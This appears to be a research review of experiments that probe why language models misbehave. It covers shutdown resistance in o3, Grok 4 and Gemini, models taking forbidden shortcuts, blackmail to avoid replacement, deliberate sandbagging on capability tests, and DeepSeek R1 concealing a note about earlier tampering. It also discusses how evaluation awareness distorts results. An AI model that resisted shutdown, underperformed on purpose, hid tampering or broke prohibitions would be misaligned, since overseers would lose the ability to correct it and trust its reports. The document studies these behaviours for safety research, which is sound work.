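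The last condition tests whether the model values staying on as an end or only as a means. Once Gemini has submitted its answers, staying on no longer helps with the maths, so only a model that valued it as an end would still have a reason to resist. Full compliance therefore counts only against a strong form of self-preservation. Suppose three descriptions of the model are equally likely at first: it only wants to finish the task, it has a strong wish to survive that overrides instructions, or it has a weak wish to survive that gives way to them. Suppose also that the probability of complying after the task is 0.10 for a model with the strong wish and 0.98 for the other two. A single compliant run lowers the probability of a strong wish from 0.33 to 0.05 and raises the other two to 0.48 each. Further runs of this condition can't separate those two, because compliance is equally likely under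 both.

The team repeated the last three conditions on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs each, and neither model ever resisted. The true rate of resistance could still be slightly above zero after a thousand runs without it, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that resistance could reappear in a larger sample or an altered environment.

Playing along is harder to rule out. The team had a language model classify the reasoning that Gemini wrote just after the shutdown message. In the runs where Gemini didn't comply at once, it raised the possibility that the message was part of the challenge 33% of the time without a warning and 89% of the time with one. In the comments on the post, one of the investigators compared the setup to an escape room where a player finds a key, hears that taking it will end the game early, and may well assume that the real puzzle is to get around this.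 To tell whether this suspicion led Gemini to resist, an investigator would also need to know how often it came up in the runs where Gemini complied at once. Clear instructions may also make the scene look less like a puzzle, so the third condition doesn't separate playing along from unclear priority. Under both explanations, the model has misunderstood what the user wants.

### Why Palisade still found resistance

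Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Clearer and stronger instructions affected how often models resisted shutdown, but didn't always stop them from resisting. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) breaks down some of the results by model. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. A plain instruction to allow it in the user's message reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the instruction added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but in only 2% with a statement that the instruction took priority over literally any other.

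The two teams therefore hardly disagree about o3. Most of the remaining resistance in these figures comes from Grok 4, which the Google DeepMind team did not test. A strong tendency to finish tasks fits Grok 4's behaviour better than unclear priority between the task and the shutdown. An instruction to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished made the priority clear, but it lowered resistance by only 5 points.

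Another of Palisade's findings also counts against unclear priority as the explanation. Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions that normally outrank the user's. If unclear priority were the only problem, moving the instruction there should have made models obey it more often.

Wording accounts for part of the difference between the two teams' results. When the Google DeepMind team ran Palisade's clarified instructions in its own environment, they produced less compliance than the Google DeepMind version. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small one-week replication, separates wording from environment more cleanly. It ran o4-mini in Palisade's environment and used Palisade's measure of resistance. With one of Palisade's original prompts, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with the 23.4%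 that Palisade found in a larger sample. With prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's, it resisted in none. The new prompts changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions all at once, so the replication doesn't show which change mattered.

The two teams also measured different things. Palisade counted only successful interference, whereas the Google DeepMind team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. A model that looked around before accepting the shutdown would pass Palisade's test but fail Google DeepMind's, so the 93% in the condition without a warning can't be compared with Palisade's rates. The different measures can't explain why only Palisade found resistance under clear instructions, because Google DeepMind's stricter definition should have made its failure rate higher. That difference must come from the wording, the environment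 or the choice of models.

### Does obedience count against instrumental reasoning?

Instrumental reasoning is working out what would help achieve a goal. The theory of instrumental convergence holds that some means, such as staying on, would serve so many goals that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. A critic commenting on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argued that the experiments don't count against this theory. The critic said a model may recognise that avoiding shutdown would help it and still not find this a strong enough reason to override an explicit instruction. On this view, clear instructions would produce full compliance without removing the reasoning, so researchers should measure how strong the reasoning is.

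A defender of the post replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, the model avoids shutdown because it would stop the model from finishing its current task, in this case maths problems. The general kind would be a tendency, acquired in training, to preserve itself whatever the task. The defender thought narrow reasoning and instruction following explained all the results, so the results added no evidence for the general kind, though they didn't rule it out.

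The critic was not much reassured by this, because a model that works out anew in each task that staying on is useful will resist shutdown every time, even without a lasting wish to survive. The defender thought the source of the goal mattered a great deal, because if it came from the instructions, developers could add a constraint in plain language and expect the model to respect it. The critic expected such constraints to work only for the behaviour they cover, and thought a model that had learned to accept shutdown might still act against its user in some other way.

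Both sides accept that the model chose the maths because staying on was useful for the task. Unclear instructions explain why it had a choice to make, but not why it so often chose the maths. Another commenter doubted that the original warning was unclear. Someone taking a maths quiz who had been told to hand over the pen if asked would not normally hide it.

The dispute affects how investigators should interpret these tests. Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised on *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which gives the rule that if clarifying the priorities eliminates a behaviour, the behaviour probably came from ambiguous instructions. If the critic is right, investigators who follow this rule will attribute too much behaviour to ambiguity, because a clear instruction would also suppress behaviour that came from instrumental reasoning.

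Kroiz and colleagues applied the rule to a test in which a model read that it would not be deployed, and would lose some of its abilities, if it scored above 50% in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1, which could score nearly 100%, stayed at or below the limit in 60.5% of runs, which looked like self-preservation. But the instructions also included a statement that the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, and R1 often interpreted this in its reasoning as a request to score low. The rate fell to 6.5% with one set of clarifications and 4.2% with another, close to the rate of ordinary errors. Both sets also made the consequences less prominent, one by labelling them as a note for developers and the other by moving them to a list of past changes at the end of the file. This could have reduced their influence even on a model trying to avoid them, so the test doesn't isolate the effect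 of the ambiguity.

### Changing how useful the forbidden act is

An investigator could separate the two views by keeping a clear instruction fixed and changing how useful it would be to disobey. In the maths environment, every run could contain the same order to allow the shutdown. In some runs, another program would finish the remaining problems after the shutdown, and in others they would be left unfinished. If the model weighs the usefulness of disobeying against the instruction, it should resist more often when the problems would be left unfinished. The change should make no difference if the model resists only when the user's wishes are unclear, because the order is clear in every run. Grok 4 would suit this test because its resistance rate of 67% leaves room for both a rise and a fall.

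*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) applied the same idea to seven simulated office tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or overriding a scheduled shutdown. The researchers ran ten models three times on each version of each task, for 210 runs per condition.

| Rule about the shortcut | Official procedure | Shortcut useful? | Runs with the shortcut |
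|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Works | Yes | 1.9% |
| Forbidden | Blocked | Yes | 17.6% |
| Vague | Works | Yes | 6.7% |
| Permitted | Works | Yes | 8.1% |
| Permitted | Works | No | 0.5% |

When the shortcut was permitted but useless, the models almost never took it, so permission alone doesn't explain the 8.1%. The two "forbidden" rows bear more directly on the dispute. The models broke the same prohibition about nine times as often when the shortcut was the only way to finish. The critic's account predicts this, since it holds that an instruction normally outweighs the usefulness of breaking it, but sometimes doesn't when breaking it becomes more useful. Raising the stakes of the task had no effect on the rate, and adding an existential threat lowered it by half a point, so these results don't support self-preservation as the motive.

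The defender can also point out that models respected the prohibition in more than four fifths of runs, even when the official procedure was blocked. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts, while the two Gemini models took 57 of the 86. In a follow-up, reminding the Gemini models of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also warn that blocking the procedure tests whether a model can find a way round it as well as whether it is willing to. Many of the shortcuts had nothing to do with staying on, so the shutdown version of the test would still be worth running.

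None of this would reveal a general wish to survive, because in each case the model has a task that the forbidden act would help it finish. To test for such a wish, an investigator has to remove both the task and the instruction to accept shutdown, then see whether the model still avoids shutdown. The run in which Gemini had finished its maths comes close, but it still contained an order to shut down. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggested giving the model the competing goal through further training instead of the prompt, and one of the investigators expected resistance to be stronger in that case.

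Another comment cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic that points towards a wish to survive. Anthropic gave models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would share their goals. Most models still blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. In their reasoning, they sometimes appealed to self-preservation and sometimes doubted that the replacement would share their goals. That doubt would again make avoiding replacement a means of protecting those goals. Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup.

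## Separating several motives at once

Some models in the shutdown and office tests may have had more than one reason to break a rule, which can make each reason hard to detect. For example, a courier might take a short road to save both time and fuel. She would still take it to save time if her employer started paying for the fuel, or to save fuel if the employer dropped the deadline instead. An investigator who tried only one change at a time would conclude that neither time nor fuel matters to the courier, although she might choose another road if both changes were made together.

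Suppose each of two reasons would lead an agent to act with probability 0.9, and the reasons work independently. With both present, the agent acts with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Removing either reason lowers this only to 0.9, while removing both lowers it to 0.

An investigator can make the opposite mistake when an agent needs both reasons to act. If it acts with probability 0.9 when both are present and never otherwise, removing either one stops the behaviour, so each reason looks like the whole explanation. To tell these cases apart, the investigator needs to test four conditions: both reasons, each one alone, and neither.

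### The funding email

Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues (2026) found overlapping motives while doing model forensics, which means investigating why a model did something suspicious. They asked Kimi K2.5, an openly available language model, to improve an email in which a company in Myanmar asked investors for money. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning about this to the email.

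The researchers read the model's written reasoning to list candidate motives, then edited the scenario to remove them.

| Change to the scenario | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Harmless content in the legal review | 0% |
| Ethical content removed (the client watches vehicles, not people) | 35% |
| No mention that people rarely check the logs | 51% |
| Review states that investors face no risk | 54% |
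| Review states that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Model learns that a warning would seriously damage the company | 64% |
| Several factors removed together | about 3% |

The model added no warnings when the review was harmless, so it was reacting to the surveillance rather than adding warnings out of habit. Among the edits aimed at a single motive, removing the ethical content had the largest effect, but the remaining 35% points to other motives. Protecting the company doesn't seem to be one of them, since the prospect of serious damage to it made almost no difference.

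When the review was harmless, the model added no warnings, with or without the sentence about the logs. Singh and colleagues call the sentence an enabling factor because it makes the model more likely to act on a concern but doesn't create the concern.

The company's country shows how one reason can conceal another.

| Reasons already removed | Company in Myanmar | Company in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
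| None | 65% | 59% |
| Ethical and legal reasons | 18% | 13% |
| Ethical and legal reasons, and the sign of misrepresentation | 19% | 3% |

The sign of misrepresentation was a sentence saying that the company's investor materials described the client's work only as "regional security services". The rate was 18% originally, 19% with that sentence deleted, 13% with the company moved to Sweden, and 3% with both changes. Either the country or the vague description alone was enough to sustain most of the original rate, as with time and fuel in the courier example.

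Singh and colleagues also varied the recipient while keeping the surveillance content the same. The model added a warning to 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% to investors and 56% to a potential buyer of the company. The rate was 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator, 16% for an internal newsletter and 11% for landlords. They argue that a purely ethical objection would produce more even rates, and conclude that the model mainly warns readers who could lose money by acting on incomplete information.

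These results rule out an objection that doesn't depend on the audience. But a board and a landlord differ in more than their financial stake, because changing the recipient also changes the purpose of the email and how much the company could reasonably keep confidential. Concern for the minority and concern for the reader may also depend on each other. An investigator could check this by testing each recipient with and without the ethical content.

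### The model's stated reasons

In another set of runs, the model had to justify each change it made to the email. When it added a warning, it nearly always cited investor protection and legal compliance, and it cited ethical concerns in 84% of cases. This count puts ethics third, but removing the ethical content had nearly three times the effect of removing the risk to investors. Counting mentions can't rank motives that a model usually lists together. When the researchers made the model rank five motives, it most often put human rights first, and investor protection came fourth overall, which fits the experiments better than the counts do.

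A model's answers about its own conduct can also fail to predict what it does. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compares models' choices in written dilemmas with their behaviour on programming tasks that contained a contradictory test. Across 21 combinations of model and pressure, willingness to cheat in the dilemmas was almost uncorrelated with actual cheating (rank correlation 0.08). Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas, but it cheated in 83 of 120 programming episodes. In 70 of those 83, it openly explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test.

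### Two causes that need each other

Singh and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a test of DeepSeek R1. During a maths test, the model found a note from an earlier instance of itself. The earlier instance explained that it had replaced the questions with very easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 was then asked on a form whether it had noticed anything suspicious.

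| Author of the tampering | Reason for it | R1 concealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier instance of the model | To prevent use in weapons | 46.9% |
| A whistleblowing developer | To prevent use in weapons | 7.4% |
| Earlier instance of the model | For fun | 1 of 86 runs |

The last row controlled for a misunderstanding. R1 might have answered "no" because it thought the form didn't cover the note, but then it should have answered "no" here too.

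The researchers tentatively conclude that R1 was mainly trying to be consistent with its earlier self, and that its objection to weapons mattered less. In the other models they tested, changing the note's author reduced concealment by at most half. Greater trust in its own notes doesn't seem to explain R1's drop, since it expressed doubt about the note in its reasoning at similar rates for both authors (12.2% and 16.6%).

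But removing the good reason reduced concealment more than removing the earlier self. R1 seems to have needed both, so these figures don't show that either was the main motive. Both also affected R1's behaviour across a wider set of authors and reasons.

### Resampling the written reasoning

Investigators can also intervene on a model's reasoning by resampling it. They stop the reasoning just before a chosen sentence, let the model continue many times, and compare the outcomes. To remove an idea completely, they reject any new sentence that expresses it and sample again. When Singh and colleagues removed sentences about the note's author in this way, R1's concealment rate fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. Those sentences therefore contributed to concealment, but most of it persisted without them.

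Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used resampling to test whether self-preservation leads models to blackmail. In their scenario, a model facing replacement has damaging information about an executive. They collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. They measured a sentence's importance as

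importance(S) = D_KL[p(outcome | the content of S never appears) ‖ p(outcome | S is present)]

S is the sentence, and the outcome is one of six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. The content must never appear because a model often repeats an idea a few lines after someone deletes it. The researchers define an idea's resilience as the number of interventions needed to keep it out.

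Self-preservation statements had the lowest resilience of any category, at roughly one to four interventions, and an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, an importance of 0.002 would correspond to a shift of about 3 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan mattered more. Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation statements were mostly justifications after the fact.

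This is evidence about the statements, but a model could still act on a motive it never writes down. *Thought Branches* shows how in another experiment, where the researchers added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions and studied reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. When they copied parts of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint, the model still became more likely to give the hinted answer, and each additional sentence usually raised the likelihood a little. To test the motive itself, an investigator would need to remove the threat of replacement from the scenario and rerun it.

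### Varying twelve factors at once

Four conditions are enough to separate two possible motives, but twelve motives produce at least 4,096 combinations, too many for an investigator to study each one closely. A factorial design instead varies every factor independently in the same set of runs. Investigators can then estimate each factor's average effect across runs in which the other factors are sometimes present and sometimes absent.

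*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) applied this design at the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant choosing messages for a chief executive could suppress a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. They drew the value of each factor at random for each run and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

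| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Instructions against misaligned behaviour |
| Conflict between the model's values and people's | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| Threat of replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Human review of the model's actions | Amount of irrelevant content |
| Whether the act would achieve its purpose | Date of the scenario |
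| Privacy of the model's reasoning | Name of the tag around the reasoning |

The strategic factors affect how useful the forbidden act would be to an agent pursuing a goal, though the researchers describe the division as a judgement call. They estimated the effects with a logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))))

F₁ to F₁₂ are the factors. Each c is the contribution of a factor's current value, and b is a baseline for that model and environment. The sum in the inner brackets is the logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability that the act happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.2 gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4.

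An odds ratio is the factor by which a change multiplies the odds. If goal conflict raises the sum by 0.7, it multiplies the odds by exp(0.7), which is about 2. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, 33% to about 50%, and 96% to about 98%. The researchers prefer this scale because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points.

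The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or not to. To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers calculated

strategic share = (A − B + C) / 2C

A is the improvement in the regression's fit from the strategic factors alone, B from the non-strategic factors alone, and C from all twelve. The formula averages A and C − B, which is what the strategic factors add once the others are in the regression. If A is 60, B is 50 and C is 100, the share is 0.55. The actual share was slightly over half on average and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It showed no clear trend with capability, although more capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict.

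Whether the act would work had only a small effect, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences. But they warn that their cues about whether it would work were subtle, and they don't know whether the models noticed them. In the office tasks that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used, the models ran into the obstacle directly, and blocking the official procedure made forbidden shortcuts far more common.

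A large effect doesn't identify a motive either. Goal conflict had especially large effects on recent Claude models in an environment where a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The models counted as disobedient if they didn't send it, but many had asked the user for clarification instead, possibly just out of caution.

The regression also assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the others. This assumption fails for the funding email, where moving the company to Sweden divided the odds of a warning by 1.3 when every other reason was present, but by 7.6 when the ethical and legal reasons and the sign of misrepresentation were removed. An average effect would hide that difference. Researchers can add terms for particular pairs of factors because the factors vary independently, but twelve factors make 66 pairs, so they need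 to choose which ones to examine.

### Edits that change too much or too little

All these methods depend on the investigator changing only the intended factor. Singh and colleagues gave Kimi K2 Thinking a number-guessing problem that it could cheat on by reading a file. When they presented the problem as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the casual version also led the model to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which encourages cheating. The 20-point drop may therefore understate the effect of removing the assessment.

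An edit can also fail to change what the model believes. In the arithmetic test where R1 deliberately scored low, the researchers added a sentence saying they wanted to measure its maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, often after acknowledging the sentence and finding a reason to disregard it.

Reading the reasoning before and after an edit, and checking whether the stated motives change as expected, helps to catch both problems. In the funding email, removing the ethical content cut ethical justifications from 84% to 26% and eliminated mentions of human rights, which suggests that the edit affected the motive it targeted. Several differently worded edits with the same aim give stronger evidence than one. *Model Incrimination*, which studies six such environments, likewise relies on agreement between independent experiments, because there is no record of the true motive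 to check against.

### Circular analysis

Models seldom misbehave in the first version of a test, so researchers often adjust the scenario until the models do. If researchers then remove one factor and attribute the drop in misbehavior that follows to that factor, they are making a mistake called circular analysis.

Suppose a researcher writes 30 versions of a scenario that threatens the model with replacement and runs each 20 times. Suppose also that the true rate of misbehaviour is 5% in every version, with or without the threat. There is still about a 90% chance that at least one version produces three or more cases of misbehaviour. If the researcher picks that version, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will probably fall from 15% or more towards 5%, even though the threat had no effect.

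Fresh runs of both versions would correct for this kind of luck but not for the tuning itself, because a scenario whose details all fit together around a threat may stop working when any important detail is removed. Removing an unrelated detail of similar prominence would be a useful comparison.

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their scenarios and had to tune them. They tested each adjustment on random combinations of the factors and on randomly chosen models, aiming to raise the average rate of unsanctioned behaviour across all combinations. This avoids favouring scenarios that contain a particular factor, such as a threat, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't make the scenarios typical of ordinary use. Anthropic similarly warns that, in its own search for model failures, it often tailored scenarios to the models it was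 working with, so a lower failure rate in another model may only mean that nobody found the version that would make that model fail.

### The dispute over o3

An investigator can make the reverse mistake by searching for an edit that stops the bad behaviour and then declaring the model innocent. A published exchange about OpenAI's o3 partly concerned this danger. Singh and colleagues applied the two clarifications that had nearly stopped R1 from underperforming in arithmetic to o3, and its rate of deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, fell from 31.6% to 0%. They concluded that confusion about the user's wishes explained nearly all of the behaviour in both models, though they were less confident about o3 because they couldn't see its full reasoning.

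A critic who had worked on an earlier study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, objected in the comments that confusion couldn't explain all the evidence. In that study's version of the test, o3 sandbagged when a high score would prevent its deployment or lead to the loss of some of its abilities, but not when the score had other consequences.

One of the post's authors replied that the instructions opened by saying that the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, so only a consequence involving deployment would conflict with that sentence and cause confusion. The author proposed removing the sentence and varying the consequences again. The critic already had such results, with samples of 200. In many versions without the sentence, o3 still sandbagged to a statistically significant degree when it stood to lose deployment or abilities,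 and it showed no significant sandbagging under the control consequences. The author agreed that this answered the objection, and had already conceded that the post's conclusion was too strong for o3.

The critic and the author still disagreed about what the clarifications had shown. The critic argued that some combination of edits can almost always make misbehaviour disappear, so finding one shouldn't reassure anyone. The author answered that the team had designed the edits to remove confusion without telling the model to score well, and that they had developed the edits on R1 and tried them on o3 only once.

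That is a fair answer to the charge of searching, but it doesn't show that confusion was the only cause. If o3 sandbagged only when the instructions were unclear and it also had something to lose, either clarifying the instructions or removing the potential loss would bring the sandbagging rate to zero. The two sets of results could then both be right, as with the two causes of R1's concealment. The critic claimed only that avoiding the consequences explains part of o3's behaviour, and the results without the deployment sentence support that.

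### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or it may behave the way it thinks the test calls for. In the funding-email experiments, Kimi K2.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in fewer than 10% of runs. Its behaviour in those runs was almost the same as in the others, and Singh and colleagues left them out of the main results. They suggest that the model noticed the artificial setting without working out what the test measured. A commenter pointed out that the model might recognise the test nearly every time and mention it only occasionally, in which case the two groups of runs would look alike whether or not recognising the test affected its behaviour.

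Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always show which motives it is acting on. OpenAI reports that one model's reasoning about how it would be judged became so elaborate after extensive capabilities training that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being evaluated.

Awareness of the test distorts results most when the factor under study also affects that awareness. Suppose the model never misbehaves when it recognises the test, and goal conflict raises misbehaviour from 20% to 40% when it doesn't. Suppose goal conflict also raises the share of runs in which the model recognises the test from 30% to 46%. Observed misbehaviour would then rise from 14% to 22%, so a true effect of 20 points would look like 8.

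Järviniemi and colleagues checked whether the factors also affected awareness of being tested by running the same regression with mentions of being in a test as the outcome. In the Claude 4.5 models, goal conflicts and threats at most roughly doubled the odds of such a mention. Human review and the likely success of the act had little influence on behaviour, but they affected awareness about as much as goal conflicts and threats did. Excluding the runs that mention a test doesn't fully solve the problem, because a factor that affects awareness also changes which runs remain. Reporting the results with and without those runs would at least show how much the conclusion depends on excluding them.

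## Estimating what the agent would have done when it cannot be rerun

Removing a motive or moving a coin helps only if the investigator can run the agent again, and often only a log remains. The developer may have retired the model or may refuse access to it. If the agent was a delivery robot, nobody can restore the street to its state when the robot crossed it.

A log records what the agent did under one set of conditions, and by itself it does not constrain what the agent would have done under others. For example, a log of the coin-collecting agent touching the coin is consistent with a policy that would run away from a coin in any other position. To estimate a counterfactual from the log, the investigator needs a model of the agent, consisting of a set of policies it might have and a probability for each. The investigator then uses the log to update those probabilities, changes the condition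 of interest, works out what each policy would do, and averages the results.

### The gated room

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* works through a small example. Two identical rooms each contain a red pill and a green pill behind a gate. One gate opens at random, and the episode ends when the agent picks up a pill. The analyst has a single log of an unknown agent, in which the left gate opened and the agent took the red pill. The analyst wants to know whether the agent would also have taken the red pill if the right gate had opened.

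With access to the agent and the simulator, the analyst could reset the episode and open the other gate. The researchers assumed that this was impossible and used reference agents instead:

1. They trained two agents, rewarding one for red pills and the other for green.
2. They ran both agents repeatedly to estimate how often each took each colour.
3. They gave the two types equal prior probability, and the two gates as well.
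4. They updated the probabilities of the types using the log, then calculated the answer for the other gate.

Before taking the log into account, the probability of a red pill was 0.5. Afterward, the probability that the agent was the red-loving type was 0.996, and the probability that it would have taken the red pill behind the right gate was 0.992.

Bayes' rule gives these figures if each type takes its favourite colour with probability 0.996, whichever gate opens. The second figure is then 0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.992. The first product covers a red-loving agent that takes red again, and the second product covers a green-loving agent that took red by mistake and would have made the same mistake in the other room. The sum treats the two mistakes as independent, so it is a forecast for a new episode with the same agent.

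The researchers used only the equal prior. The table uses the same likelihoods but varies the population the unknown agent is assumed to come from.

| Reference population | P(red-loving), given the log | P(red pill if the right gate had opened) |
|---|---|---|
| Half red-loving, half green-loving | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| 1% red-loving, 99% green-loving | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% red-loving, 99.9% green-loving | 0.20 | 0.20 |
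| One third each: red-loving, green-loving, and "red on the left, green on the right" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Even if only one agent in a hundred loves red, red is still the better guess for the other room. If one in a thousand does, the log more likely records a mistake by a green-loving agent, and green becomes the better guess. A second log of the same kind would correct this by raising the probability that the agent loves red from 0.20 to 0.98.

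In the last row, the estimate would stay at 0.50 even with more logs from the left-hand room, because an agent that prefers red on the left and green on the right behaves exactly like one that always prefers red whenever the left gate opens. Changing the estimate would require a log with the right gate open. An analyst who had left this type of agent off the list would have reported 0.99 from the same evidence.

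The researchers acknowledge that nobody can verify such a counterfactual by observation, and that it has no meaningful answer without a suitable reference population. Such a population can be hard to find for language models. In Palisade's shutdown experiments, o3 and Grok 4 responded so differently to the same instruction that using either one to predict the other would have worked poorly.

### Predicting where a walker would have gone

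Training a reference agent for every possible goal soon becomes impractical. A neural network can instead learn from many agents' trajectories how goals, beliefs and behaviour are related. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated pedestrians who walked to one of 24 places, such as cafés and classrooms. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences and sometimes wrongly believed that a few of the places were closed.

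The network takes as input a pedestrian's earlier trajectories and current path so far. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then predicts the destination from those estimates and the current path. To test a counterfactual, an investigator can edit one of the estimates, for example by marking a café as closed, and read off the new prediction.

Given the complete path, the network identified the destination correctly in only 55.6% of episodes for familiar pedestrians and 56.9% for new ones, the best result among the learned models. A Bayesian planner given the way the pedestrians chose their routes was correct in 93.1%. A complete path ends at the destination, so most of the errors come from the network. It averages over all the points on a path, which reduces the weight of the last one, and it did slightly better when the final tenth of the path was hidden. With only half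 the path, it was marginally more accurate than the planner (36.3% against 34.8%).

For the counterfactual test, the researchers stopped each episode halfway, edited the network's estimate of the pedestrian's preferences or beliefs, and recorded the destination it predicted. They then made the same edit to the simulated pedestrian and let the simulator choose a destination. The two destinations matched in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the type of edit and the set of pedestrians. The simulator's choice was among the network's top five predictions in 33% to 47% of cases, whereas five places picked at random would include it 21% of the time. Even a perfect predictor would miss some choices, because the simulator picks partly at random among the places a pedestrian likes.

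Some destinations are popular with everyone, so a network could beat random picking by always listing the same five. To check for this, Doering and colleagues shuffled the simulator's destinations among comparable episodes and measured the agreement again. Agreement was higher with the true pairing than with the shuffled ones in every condition (adjusted p ≤ 0.0016). The predictions therefore contained information about the particular episode, but this does not mean they were accurate. The researchers describe the result as counterfactual consistency and do not claim to predict counterfactual behaviour in full.

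Edits to beliefs worked much less well than edits to preferences. Giving a pedestrian the preferences typical of another activity raised the probability of that activity's places by 13 to 34 percentage points on average. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its probability by only 1.5 to 2.4 points, although a simulated pedestrian who believed a place was closed would never go there. False beliefs were rare in training, and a version of the network without an estimate of beliefs predicted ordinary destinations about as well as the full network. Accuracy on logged behaviour is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on a counterfactual, especially when the counterfactual depends on something that rarely affected the logged behaviour.

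### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Simulated pedestrians have preferences and beliefs that somebody wrote down, which language models lack. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, get round this by running the counterfactuals first and then asking a predictor to guess the results. Their system, CHIVE, automates the kind of prompt edits that Singh and colleagues made by hand. It works in four steps:

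1. It gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. A second language model, the investigator, reads the responses and picks out surprising behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

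In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It stated the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two parameters to a and b, the error occurred in 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused it.

The written explanations may still be incomplete, so the researchers tested predictors only on the measured results. A predictor received the original transcript, a description of the behaviour and one proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer was "yes" for edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points and "no" for those that had changed it by at most 15. The edits in the "no" cases were plausible, because the investigator had chosen each one as worth trying.

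Claude Opus 4.8 classified 73% of the effective edits and 74% of the ineffective ones correctly from the transcript alone. The table scores three predictors on 1,294 edits for Gemma. Each score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen effective edit above a randomly chosen ineffective one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
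|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The three tools interpret Gemma's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features. None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's score clearly worse.

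The tools usually picked up the feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but these were already visible in the transcript. The predictor needed the causal link between them, which the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included for only 3 of 479 effective edits. The descriptions could also mislead. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default eliminated the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, of whom xQc is one, and the predictor lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 0.56 to 0.32.

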